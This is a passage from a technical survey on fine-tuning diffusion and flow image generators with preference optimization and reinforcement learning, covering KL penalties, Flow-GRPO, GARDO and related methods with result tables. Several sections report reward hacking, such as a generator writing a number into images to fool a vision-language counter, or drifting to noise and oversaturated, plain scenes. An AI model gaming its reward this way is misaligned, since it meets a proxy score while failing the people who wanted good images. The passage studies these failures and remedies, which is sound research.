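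Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in another toy problem and proposed a different remedy. They trained a small diffusion model on a circle in 32-dimensional space, where each point has one direction along the circle and 31 off it. When the right half of the circle was preferred, Diffusion-DPO and two related methods moved samples to the right, but many ended up off the circle.

Their method, Anisotropic Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization (APO), estimates which directions lead off the surface from the base model itself. Near the surface, the base model's noise prediction changes quickly when a point moves off it and slowly when the point moves along it. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix of the prediction's rates of change, captures this difference. APO replaces the squared length of a prediction error $\delta$ with

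$$R(\delta)=\|\delta\|^2+\lambda\,\|J^{\top}\delta\|^2,$$

so errors in the sensitive directions count for more. Computing $J$ in full would be impractical, so APO nudges the noisy image in a random direction and measures how much the base model's prediction changes. On the circle, its samples stayed close to the data while moving to the preferred half.

This also gives a rough view of the geometry of real images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 values each. Wang and colleagues found that the base model was fairly sensitive in about 12,000 directions and much less sensitive in the rest. This suggests that real images lie on a surface with thousands of dimensions, but the finding describes the base model's predictions, which may not match the true set of good images.

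The case for APO depends on its experiments, because it isn't obvious from the loss why the method should prevent drift. The new measure applies to the loser as well as the winner, so it also strengthens the incentive to raise the loser's error in the sensitive directions, and both errors could still rise.

Wang and colleagues trained models on Pick-a-Pic and tracked their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photographs. FID generally rose under Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-SDPO and other methods, on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Under APO, it fell from about 20 to 16.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two measures of variety also stayed higher under APO than under Diffusion-DPO, and the difference grew during training. In a study with 40 participants on SDXL, people preferred APO's images in 78% of comparisons for realism and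 76% for aesthetic quality.

Diffusion-SDPO's rising FID suggests that keeping the winner's error from rising isn't enough to keep a model's own samples close to real photographs. But neither FID nor GenEval can establish manifold drift. People may prefer pictures that are more vivid or stylised than photographs, and a model that learns this preference will move away from the photographs even if all its pictures are good.

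## An explicit KL penalty: Flow-GRPO with and without it

Diffusion-DPO and its variants compare the model with its base on images from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning scores images the model has just generated, so developers can measure the KL penalty on those images and add it to the training objective as a separate term. Flow-GRPO trained the same generator with and without this term, so the comparison is a useful test of the penalty.

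### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to high reward more likely, so it needs a probability for each action. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gets these probabilities by treating each denoising step as a decision. The network receives the prompt, the noise level and a noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which makes the probability of each action easy to compute. The paper's method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), generates images with the current model, scores the finished images, and raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores.

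DDPO has no KL penalty, and some of its rewards were easy to exploit. When Black and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for images that compress badly, it eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. In another run, a vision-language model checked whether pictures showed the right number of animals, and the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. To deal with this, Black and colleagues manually picked the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

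In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at the same time and added a KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with ImageReward, a predictor of human preference, as the reward. For "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it gave high scores on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic predictor. This comparison covers one prompt and 50 images per model. In a larger run on 104 prompts, with a penalty ten times weaker, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43, but there was no matching run without the penalty.

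### One round of Flow-GRPO

Neither method works directly on a flow model, because the starting noise determines the whole path and leaves no choice at any step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore replace the deterministic sampler with a random one. For a step of size $h$ towards a cleaner image, the new rule is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z ,$$

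where $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. The sampler thus removes a little more of the old noise than before and puts fresh noise in its place. If the velocities are exact and the steps are tiny, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as under the original sampler.

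Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is the noise level. At $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. They settled on 0.7 because raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much higher levels ruined the images and made training fail.

In each round, the model generates a group of 24 images for a prompt. It uses 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which makes the images visibly worse but speeds up training more than fourfold. The lower quality matters little because the method only compares images within the group. Each image's score $r_i$ becomes an advantage,

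$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

For example, if four images score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the steps that produced the first image more likely and those that produced the last one less likely. This group comparison comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers first used on language models.

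Let $q_t$ be the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Flow-GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(q_t A,\ \text{clip}(q_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big],$$

averaged over the images in the group and their denoising steps. The clipping removes the incentive to push $q_t$ further once it has moved by more than $c$ in the rewarded direction.

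Clipping discourages the model from moving away from the version that generated the current batch. Each new batch comes from an updated model, so many small updates can still carry the model arbitrarily far from its base. The KL penalty discourages this drift by always comparing the model with the frozen base model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how strong the penalty is in practice. When a group's scores are close together, the division magnifies their differences but not the KL term. Halving the spread has roughly the same effect as halving beta for that prompt.

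### The KL divergence of one step

From the same noisy image $x_t$, the current model and the reference model each give a bell curve over the next image. The curves have different centres, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, but the same variance, $s^2=\sigma_t^2h$, because the sampler fixes the noise. At any point $x$, the log-ratio of the two densities is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

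The KL divergence is the average of this over draws from the current model. Those draws scatter around $\mu_\theta$, so on average their squared distance from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is larger by exactly $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}.$$

Both centres come from the sampling rule above. The terms that contain only $x_t$ cancel, leaving the difference between the two velocities:

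$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^{2}\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

Computing the penalty therefore takes one extra run of the reference network per step. At $t=0.5$ with $a=0.7$ and $h=0.1$, $\sigma_t$ is 0.7 and the KL is the squared velocity difference times $0.05\times(1.43+0.35)^2\approx 0.158$.

With steps of equal size, this weight is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. It is about 0.018 at $t=0.9$ and 1.42 at $t=0.1$, so the penalty for the same change in velocity is about 80 times as large near the finished image as near pure noise. Because the early steps set the layout, the penalty restricts changes to fine detail more than it restricts rearranging objects.

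The weight also depends on the sampler. At $t=0.5$, the same velocity difference gives a KL penalty about 32 times as large with a noise level of 0.1 as with 0.7. A value of beta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise level and the number of steps.

### Why the path gives an upper bound

The sum of these step penalties measures the KL between whole denoising paths. It splits into two parts:

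$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{final images}) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{routes to } x_0)\big].$$

The last term compares the paths the two models take to the same image. It can't be negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the KL between the final images. Fan and colleagues prove this bound for diffusion models whose paths start from the same distribution of noise, and the same argument applies to Flow-GRPO's sampler.

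The KL between paths can be much larger than the KL between final images. For example, a base model might first draw a blob on the left or right of the canvas, with equal probability. A left blob becomes a cat 90% of the time and a dog otherwise, and a right blob does the reverse. If a fine-tuned model swaps these percentages, both models still produce half cats and half dogs. The KL between their final images is zero, but the KL between their paths is 1.76 nats. A path penalty would discourage this change even though no user could notice it.

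Reducing the sampler's noise makes the bound looser still. In the limit of no noise, any difference in velocity makes the path KL infinite, even if the two models produce almost the same images.

Penalising the path can also lower the reward that training can reach, because training cannot change the starting noise, which always comes from the same bell curve. If training could reweight whole paths, including their starting noise, the ideal final images would be the same as under a penalty on the images alone. In the three-image example at $\beta=1$, suppose that the starting noise already decides which image the base model draws. Turning any B path into an A path then makes the KL infinite, so the best penalised model leaves A at 0.40, whereas a penalty on final images would let it rise to 0.64. Fresh noise during sampling reduces this problem because one starting noise can then lead to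 several images.

Diffusion-DPO starts from the same path penalty, as Zhang and colleagues note, but applies it to noised training images. DPOK and Flow-GRPO measure it along the paths the model takes. DPOK doesn't follow the penalty's exact gradient, because it ignores how an early step affects the KL of later ones by determining which noisy images they start from. Fan and colleagues leave this effect out to save computation and report that the method works well without it. Flow-GRPO's objective also leaves it out, since it averages over images generated with the weights from before the update.

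### Scores with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks: GenEval prompts about objects and their arrangement, prompts that ask for a sign with specific words, and general prompts scored by PickScore. They set beta to 0.04 for the first two and 0.01 for the third. To check for side effects, they tested each model on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that doesn't target any of the three tasks. They scored the images with metrics including DeQA, which measures low-level image quality, and UnifiedReward, a general preference predictor.

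| Model | Score on its own task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| GenEval, without KL | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Text, with KL | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| Text, without KL | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
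| PickScore, with KL | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |
| PickScore, without KL | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty barely affects the final reward but greatly affects the four other measures. Without it, the GenEval model scores much worse than the base model on all four. With it, the aesthetic and DeQA scores fall slightly and the two preference scores rise. Neither the GenEval reward nor a text reader's score changes if the rest of the image deteriorates.

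The penalised model also improved on kinds of prompts that were not in its training. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues left 20 kinds of object out of training, and the score on prompts about those objects rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts for five or six.

With PickScore as the reward, by contrast, every quality score rises even without the penalty, so the table alone gives little reason to use it. But without it the images converge on a single style, and different starting noises give nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues show that the penalty prevents this collapse in their samples. None of the four measures detects the collapse because each scores one image at a time. The other preference scores are also a poor independent check on this task because they reward much the same qualities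 as PickScore.

Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still show reward hacking with the KL penalty, and that training takes longer with it than without it.

### Is the penalty the same as stopping early?

Black and colleagues lean towards the view that a KL penalty only slows the model down, in which case a developer could drop it and choose an earlier checkpoint. They cite work on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggesting that a KL penalty may be equivalent to early stopping in practice. Liu and colleagues disagree, citing learning curves in which penalised runs take longer but eventually match the reward of unpenalised ones, with image quality intact.

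The final scores alone can't settle the question. Both GenEval runs end at 0.95, but the unpenalised run could have reached that score early and then drifted for many more updates with no further gain. A proper test compares the images from when each run first reaches a given reward. Liu and colleagues tuned beta to keep the KL small and nearly constant, so the unpenalised run's stopping point should be chosen with equal care.

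The objective gives a good reason to expect a KL penalty and early stopping to have different effects. Stopping early keeps all the drift so far, including drift that earned no reward, while a penalty keeps pulling the model back towards the base model. If training on the three-image example has left B at 0.05 and C at 0.31, restoring their original ratio of two to one lowers the KL without reducing the reward, so only training with the penalty pushes towards that correction.

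Some evidence points the other way. Tang and colleagues' language models followed much the same curve of quality against KL at different penalty strengths (beta), but the penalty acted on fixed pairs, so it could not correct drift in the model's own samples. Black and colleagues trained DDPO without a penalty on DPOK's four test prompts and got better scores than Fan and colleagues had reported. But they used a learning rate 30 times higher, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty. On the prompt about four wolves, Black and colleagues' aesthetic score began to fall within the first 25,000 generated images.

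For GenEval and text rendering, the evidence supports Liu and colleagues. Image quality differs widely at equal reward, and in He and colleagues' text run without the penalty, the preference score had fallen well below the base model's by the time text accuracy reached 0.93. Early stopping is still reasonable when a developer can inspect checkpoints and doesn't need the final gains in reward.

### What the released models learned

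An average over a benchmark can hide losses on individual prompts. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested the released GenEval models on 553 prompts that aren't in Flow-GRPO's training set. They generated 32 images per prompt with each model, using the same starting noises. Their scoring rule requires exactly the requested number of objects, while the official rule often accepts extras, so the base model scores 0.51 instead of about 0.63.

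The second column below gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the base model's 32 images was correct. The other columns give the share of individual images that were correct.

| Skill | Base model | Base model, any of 32 | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
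| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For the first four skills, the base model could already draw almost everything and mainly lacked reliability. Zhang and Liu call this gain in reliability "sharpening". A developer could get much of it without any drift by generating several images with the base model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Choosing the best of eight recovers 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, but takes eight times as much computation per image.

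On position prompts, by contrast, the base model never solved 31 of the 100 in 32 attempts, while the penalised model solves those 31 in 93% of its images. Zhang and Liu call this gain "unlocking". The base model often failed to draw both objects, and when it did draw both, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time. Most of these arrangements were rare rather than impossible for the base model, which solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once when given 128 attempts. Still, the penalised model moved a long way from the base distribution here. The penalty's low weight on the early steps, which set the layout, may have helped, but Zhang and Liu don't test this.

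They attribute the difference between the skills to the network's shared weights. Many position prompts fail because the base model attends too little to words such as "left of". A success on one such prompt moves the weights in a direction that also helps the others, including prompts with no successes. They support this explanation by testing its predictions, but they don't measure whether the updates from different prompts point the same way.

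A developer who stops training early could gain reliability but miss new skills that appear later. Zhang and Liu trained their own model on position prompts alone, with the same beta. After 26,000 images, its success rate had risen, but it still almost never solved prompts that the base model had failed. After 78,000 images, it solved them 45% of the time when both objects had appeared in training, and 11% to 14% when at least one had not. This was a single run on one GPU, with a smaller group size than Flow-GRPO's.

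### Which changes the penalty blocks

The average scores with and without the KL penalty are almost the same, but the two models' scores differ by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The model trained without the penalty does better on 62 of these and worse on 55. The table shows the number of correct images out of 32 for some of the most extreme cases.

| Prompt | Base model | With KL | Without KL |
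|---|---|---|---|
| A white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| A cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| A red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| A purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| An orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |

For a white sandwich, the success rate falls from 0.28 to 0.03 without the penalty and rises to 0.84 with it. Ten prompts end up more than 0.1 below the base model without the KL penalty, compared with one when it is used. Some of the smaller losses could be chance, since a drop of 0.1 is only about three images, but the drops for the sandwich and for the umbrella and couch are too large for that. Nine of the ten prompts improved with the penalty, so learning the task didn't require them to get worse.

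Every image from the unpenalised model also has the same pale background, and different starting noises lead to nearly identical compositions. A plain background probably makes objects easier for the detector to find. The reward is no higher for a varied scene, so nothing in unpenalised training opposes this loss of variety.

The penalty can also preserve the base model's mistakes. Asked for a purple bear, the base model draws a purple toy, which the detector labels as a teddy bear, so the judge marks it wrong. The penalised model keeps drawing the toy, while the unpenalised model switches to an animal and passes every time. For a brown orange, the penalised model still draws an orange-coloured fruit, while the unpenalised one draws a dried slice. Zhang and Liu suggest that each of these failures depends on how the base model interprets one phrase. If so, successes on other prompts don't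 help, and changing the interpretation raises the KL wherever the words occur.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the user wanted. A purple toy is a sensible response to "a purple bear", and when Zhang and Liu rescored the images with the detector's label for teddy bears, all of them passed. In that case, the penalty preserved a reasonable habit that the original scoring marked wrong because its definition of a bear was too narrow. The orange fruit is harder to defend because the prompt asked for brown. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since it measures only how far the model has moved.

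The penalty doesn't preserve all of the base model's variety either. Zhang and Liu measured the average distance between the features of eight images for the same prompt, which was 0.36 for the base model and 0.24 for the penalised GenEval model. The distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the removal of varied, failed images during training doesn't fully explain the loss. Across all images, the drop was largest on position prompts, where the model tends to repeat one layout with the two objects apart on a plain background.

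Zhang and Liu give no such figure for the model without KL, so it's unclear how much the penalty protects diversity. In He and colleagues' unpenalised run on object prompts, a similar measure fell by 29%, slightly less than the one-third drop with the penalty. This makes the claim that Flow-GRPO preserves diversity hard to accept without a direct comparison. But the two experiments differ in features, prompts and amount of training, so they don't show that the penalty is useless for diversity.

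### Which rewards models exploit, and how

Some of the damage depends as much on the reward as on the penalty. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and observed how the images changed. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text, so their results may not carry over exactly to flow models.

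With HPS as the reward, the images became vivid and oversaturated. Their aesthetic scores rose while their objects matched the prompt less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps. With the object detector Grounding DINO as the reward, the model generated simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and its preference and aesthetic scores fell. Using a fine-tuned language model to judge whether the image matched the prompt led to similarly plain pictures. These resemble the scenes that Flow-GRPO produces after training with GenEval's detector.

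Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier improvements, but the images remained oversaturated. All four setups also produced structural errors, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A detector can still recognise a bent racket, and a preference predictor may weight colour more heavily than the number of fingers.

To see whether rewards could detect such errors at all, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. They counted how often each reward gave the clean image a higher score, with a tie counting as half:

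| Reward or quality score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%. The detector's 58% comes mostly from ties, because it scored the two images equally in 143 pairs.

These results weaken the evidence that Flow-GRPO leaves image quality nearly unchanged. Two of the four measures in Liu and colleagues' comparison, DeQA and the aesthetic score, detect structural errors no better than chance, so a model could draw more extra limbs without lowering either score. The measures still detect other kinds of damage. For example, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the KL penalty. ImageReward and UnifiedReward are somewhat better at detecting artifacts, and both rose in the runs with the KL penalty, which is more reassuring.

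ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They refined the wording of the question automatically with about 200 labelled images. Adding this score to HPS changed the results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
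|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS with ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism, but it also removed much of the aesthetic gain and left consistency slightly below the base model's. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised all three scores, including realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so a reward that makes a stronger generator less realistic can still improve a weaker one.

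## What the penalty costs, and attempts to make it more selective

A KL penalty discourages every change to the model, including wanted ones. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, its main drawback was longer training. To measure this delay, He and colleagues stopped penalised and unpenalised runs after the same number of steps. They then tried to keep the image quality of the penalised runs without the delay, using a method called GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization).

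### The price after a fixed number of steps

All the runs below start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The object runs used GenEval as the reward for 2,000 steps, and the text runs used a text reader for 600 steps. "Unscaled" means training doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Run | Objects: GenEval | Objects: HPSv3 | Objects: diversity | Text: accuracy | Text: HPSv3 | Text: diversity |
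|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty, unscaled | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, unscaled | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

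The two unscaled GRPO runs differ only in the penalty. On object prompts, the penalty lowers the final GenEval score from 0.94 to 0.81, but it preserves almost all of the variety and leaves the HPSv3 score above the base model's instead of far below it. The text runs show the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. Some of this protection probably comes from the penalized model learning less, which gives it less opportunity to drift. A comparison at equal reward would separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include one.

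The missing scaling also makes this penalty stronger than its beta would normally make it. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25, a beta of 0.01 without scaling has the same relative weight as a beta of 0.04 with it, the value Liu and colleagues used for both tasks. Their penalised model eventually reached 0.95 on GenEval, so the penalty here seems more likely to have slowed improvement than to have capped the score at 0.81.

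A repeat of the experiment with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning method, supports this reading. After 400 steps, the GenEval score was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.72 with one. After 1,200 steps, the penalised model had reached 0.90, and its HPSv3 score was 10.04, compared with the unpenalised model's 5.66. But the penalty did little to preserve diversity, which after 1,200 steps was 13.70 with the penalty and 11.78 without it, both far below the base model's 21.84.

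He and colleagues also argue that the penalty stops a model from learning what its base model can't do. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects, again for 2,000 steps, and then asked for ten and eleven:

| Model | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
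| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly delays the new skill. With the weaker penalty, the model scores 21 percentage points below the unpenalised model on the training task but about the same on ten and eleven objects. Whether a penalty blocks new behaviour therefore depends on how strong it is and how long the developer is willing to train.

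### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO's first change follows from the closed-form solution. If two images are equally likely under the base model, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more common. When the proxy ranks them as people would, the developer wants that change, and a penalty only slows it down. GARDO therefore concludes that only images the proxy overrates need a penalty.

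To find those images, the method compares the proxy with two other automatic scores, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each score, it computes the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats. An image's uncertainty is its share under the proxy minus its average share under the other two. Suppose the proxy measures legible text, and an image beats 95% of the batch on it but only 30% on aesthetics and 40% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is $0.95-0.35=0.60$. An image that beats 90%, 85% and 80% has an uncertainty of only 0.075. The KL penalty initially applies to the most uncertain 10% of images, or two or three in a group of 24. The penalized fraction grows by a tenth when the average uncertainty rises above its range over the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below that range.

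The gate uses the other scores only to decide where the penalty applies, so they don't compete with the main reward. When He and colleagues instead trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy and 10% for each of the other scores, text accuracy rose much more slowly.

The argument for the gate overlooks that a KL penalty also discourages changes that don't increase any reward, such as giving every picture the same pale background. If that background doesn't lower the aesthetic score or ImageReward, the gate leaves it unpenalized.

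The second change is that He and colleagues reset the reference model to the current model whenever the measured KL passes 0.0001, and after 100 steps at the latest. Together, the gate and the resets recover about 63% of the HPSv3 score that unpenalised GRPO loses on object prompts, without lowering the GenEval score. He and colleagues never test the two separately, so most of the gain could come from either.

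The third change favours variety among high-scoring images. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in its group, measured using features from the vision network DINOv3. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a low-scoring image gains nothing by being unusual. He et al. describe this as amplifying the reward for varied images, but the distances are usually well below 1, so the formula as printed mostly shrinks positive advantages, especially for near copies.

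This weighting raises diversity on object prompts from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's score, and raises HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27. It may also explain why GARDO beats the unpenalised model at drawing ten objects, since the gate and resets only loosen a penalty. In a toy problem with several clusters of high-reward points, a strong penalty limited the model's improvement, and the model collapsed under a weak one. With the diversity weighting alone, the model found every cluster, including one that the base model produced a tenth as often as the others.

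Some of GARDO's evaluation scores are not independent of its training. The aesthetic score and ImageReward control the gate, and the diversity weighting and the diversity measure both use DINOv3 features. HPSv3 is not used in training, and on that score GARDO still ends slightly below the base model for object prompts. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after 400 steps, but its diversity was only 14.57, so the weighting evidently doesn't preserve variety under every training method.

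### What a moving reference still guarantees

In GARDO, the reference model is never more than 100 steps old, so by the end of a 2,000-step run, the penalty pulls the model being trained towards one that has already had at least 1,900 steps of training.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* works out the consequences in an idealised case. Suppose that each round of training reaches the optimum for its current reference, and that this optimum becomes the next reference. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, and after $K$ rounds the model is

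$$p^{(K)}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original base model. This is the optimum for a single round with beta divided by $K$. In the three-image example, five rounds at $\beta=1$ end exactly where one round at $\beta=0.2$ would, with A at 0.99.

The final model can be further from the base model than the drift in each round suggests. In this example, the reverse KL from one reference to the next is at most 0.12 nats, and the five values add up to 0.28, but the final model is 0.86 nats from the base model. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike distance, can be larger between two models than the sum of the steps between them.

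A moving reference therefore limits how fast the model drifts, but not how far. It also makes past mistakes permanent. If training has distorted the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good images, the penalty preserves the wrong ratio after the reference is reset instead of correcting it.

GARDO's longest text run is consistent with slow drift. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. The losses are modest, but the run is weak evidence of what would happen after 10,000 steps.

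The speed at which the reference is updated also matters. The Centered Reward Distillation experiments use a reference that gradually follows the model being trained. When it followed quickly, the reward rose sooner, but the KL from the pretrained model became unstable and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds.

Kang, Lim and colleagues apply the idea to Diffusion-DPO in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025). They argue that a frozen reference limits exploration, so they update it during training and add a regularisation term to keep it stable. In the DPO loss, copying the current model into the reference resets every log-ratio gap to zero and every pair's gradient weight to one half, so pairs the model had already separated affect training more strongly again. This helps if training stalled too early, but it also removes the mechanism that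 reduces those pairs' influence, which makes the extra regularisation important.

### Holding the guided base model fixed

Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) combines a moving reference with a second, fixed one. Its main loss uses the same cancellation as DPO, but with a whole group of images. CRD estimates each image's log-ratio from denoising errors and multiplies it by $\beta$. It then subtracts the group average from these values and from the rewards, which removes the unknown constant for the prompt, and minimises the squared difference between the two. The reference in this loss moves, so CRD adds a penalty towards the pretrained model:

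$$r\,\beta_{\text{init}}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{guided}}\|^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v_{\text{guided}}$ is the pretrained model's velocity with guidance. Using the guided model as the penalty's target makes a large difference. According to *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026), the generator Z-Image scores 0.258 on GenEval without guidance and 0.667 at a guidance scale of 5. The penalty therefore improves the network even without a reward, by teaching it to produce guided images in a single pass.

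Multiplying the penalty by the reward lets the model change freely on images that score poorly and restrains it on those that score well. The CRD paper likens this to GARDO's gate, but CRD applies the full penalty to a high-scoring image, while GARDO applies none unless the other scores disagree with the proxy.

CRD scores 0.93 on GenEval and 0.284 on HPSv2.1 without guidance at sampling time. The guided base model scores 0.63 and 0.279, and Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty scores 0.95 and 0.274. On text, CRD and penalised Flow-GRPO have nearly the same accuracy and preference scores, but CRD needs much less training time. DiffusionNFT, which has a moving reference but no fixed one, reaches a higher text accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward score falls from the base model's 0.87 to −0.81. This is good evidence for keeping a fixed reference. However, the comparison doesn't measure variety, and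 the paper acknowledges that continued training on a model's own images can reduce it.

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* argues that limiting the size of the drift is not enough, and adds a regulariser that favours updates in line with what guidance does in the pretrained model.

### Limiting each update

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, limit how far the model can move from the version that generated the current batch. Flow-GRPO tries to do this by clipping the ratio $q_t$ between the new and old probabilities of a sampling step. Let $d$ be the difference between the centres of the two bell curves, $s$ their standard deviation and $z$ the noise drawn at that step. Then

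$$\log q_t = \frac{z\cdot d}{s} - \frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term is purely random, and the second is minus the KL divergence between the two versions. At a KL of 0.0001, the first term has a standard deviation of 0.014, about 140 times the KL, so whether clipping stops an update depends mostly on noise.

Flow-DPPO computes the KL directly, which takes almost no extra work because both centres are already available. It blocks an update only if the KL exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from the previous version. Training collapsed when updates that moved the model back towards that version were blocked too.

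On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with several rewards, Flow-DPPO scored 48.1 on GenEval2, a newer test similar to GenEval, compared with 39.9 for Flow-GRPO. It also stayed closer to the pretrained model, with a reported KL of 0.0025 compared with Flow-GRPO's 0.0038. Across two generators and two samplers, Flow-DPPO had a lower KL than the matching clipped method in nine of ten comparisons.

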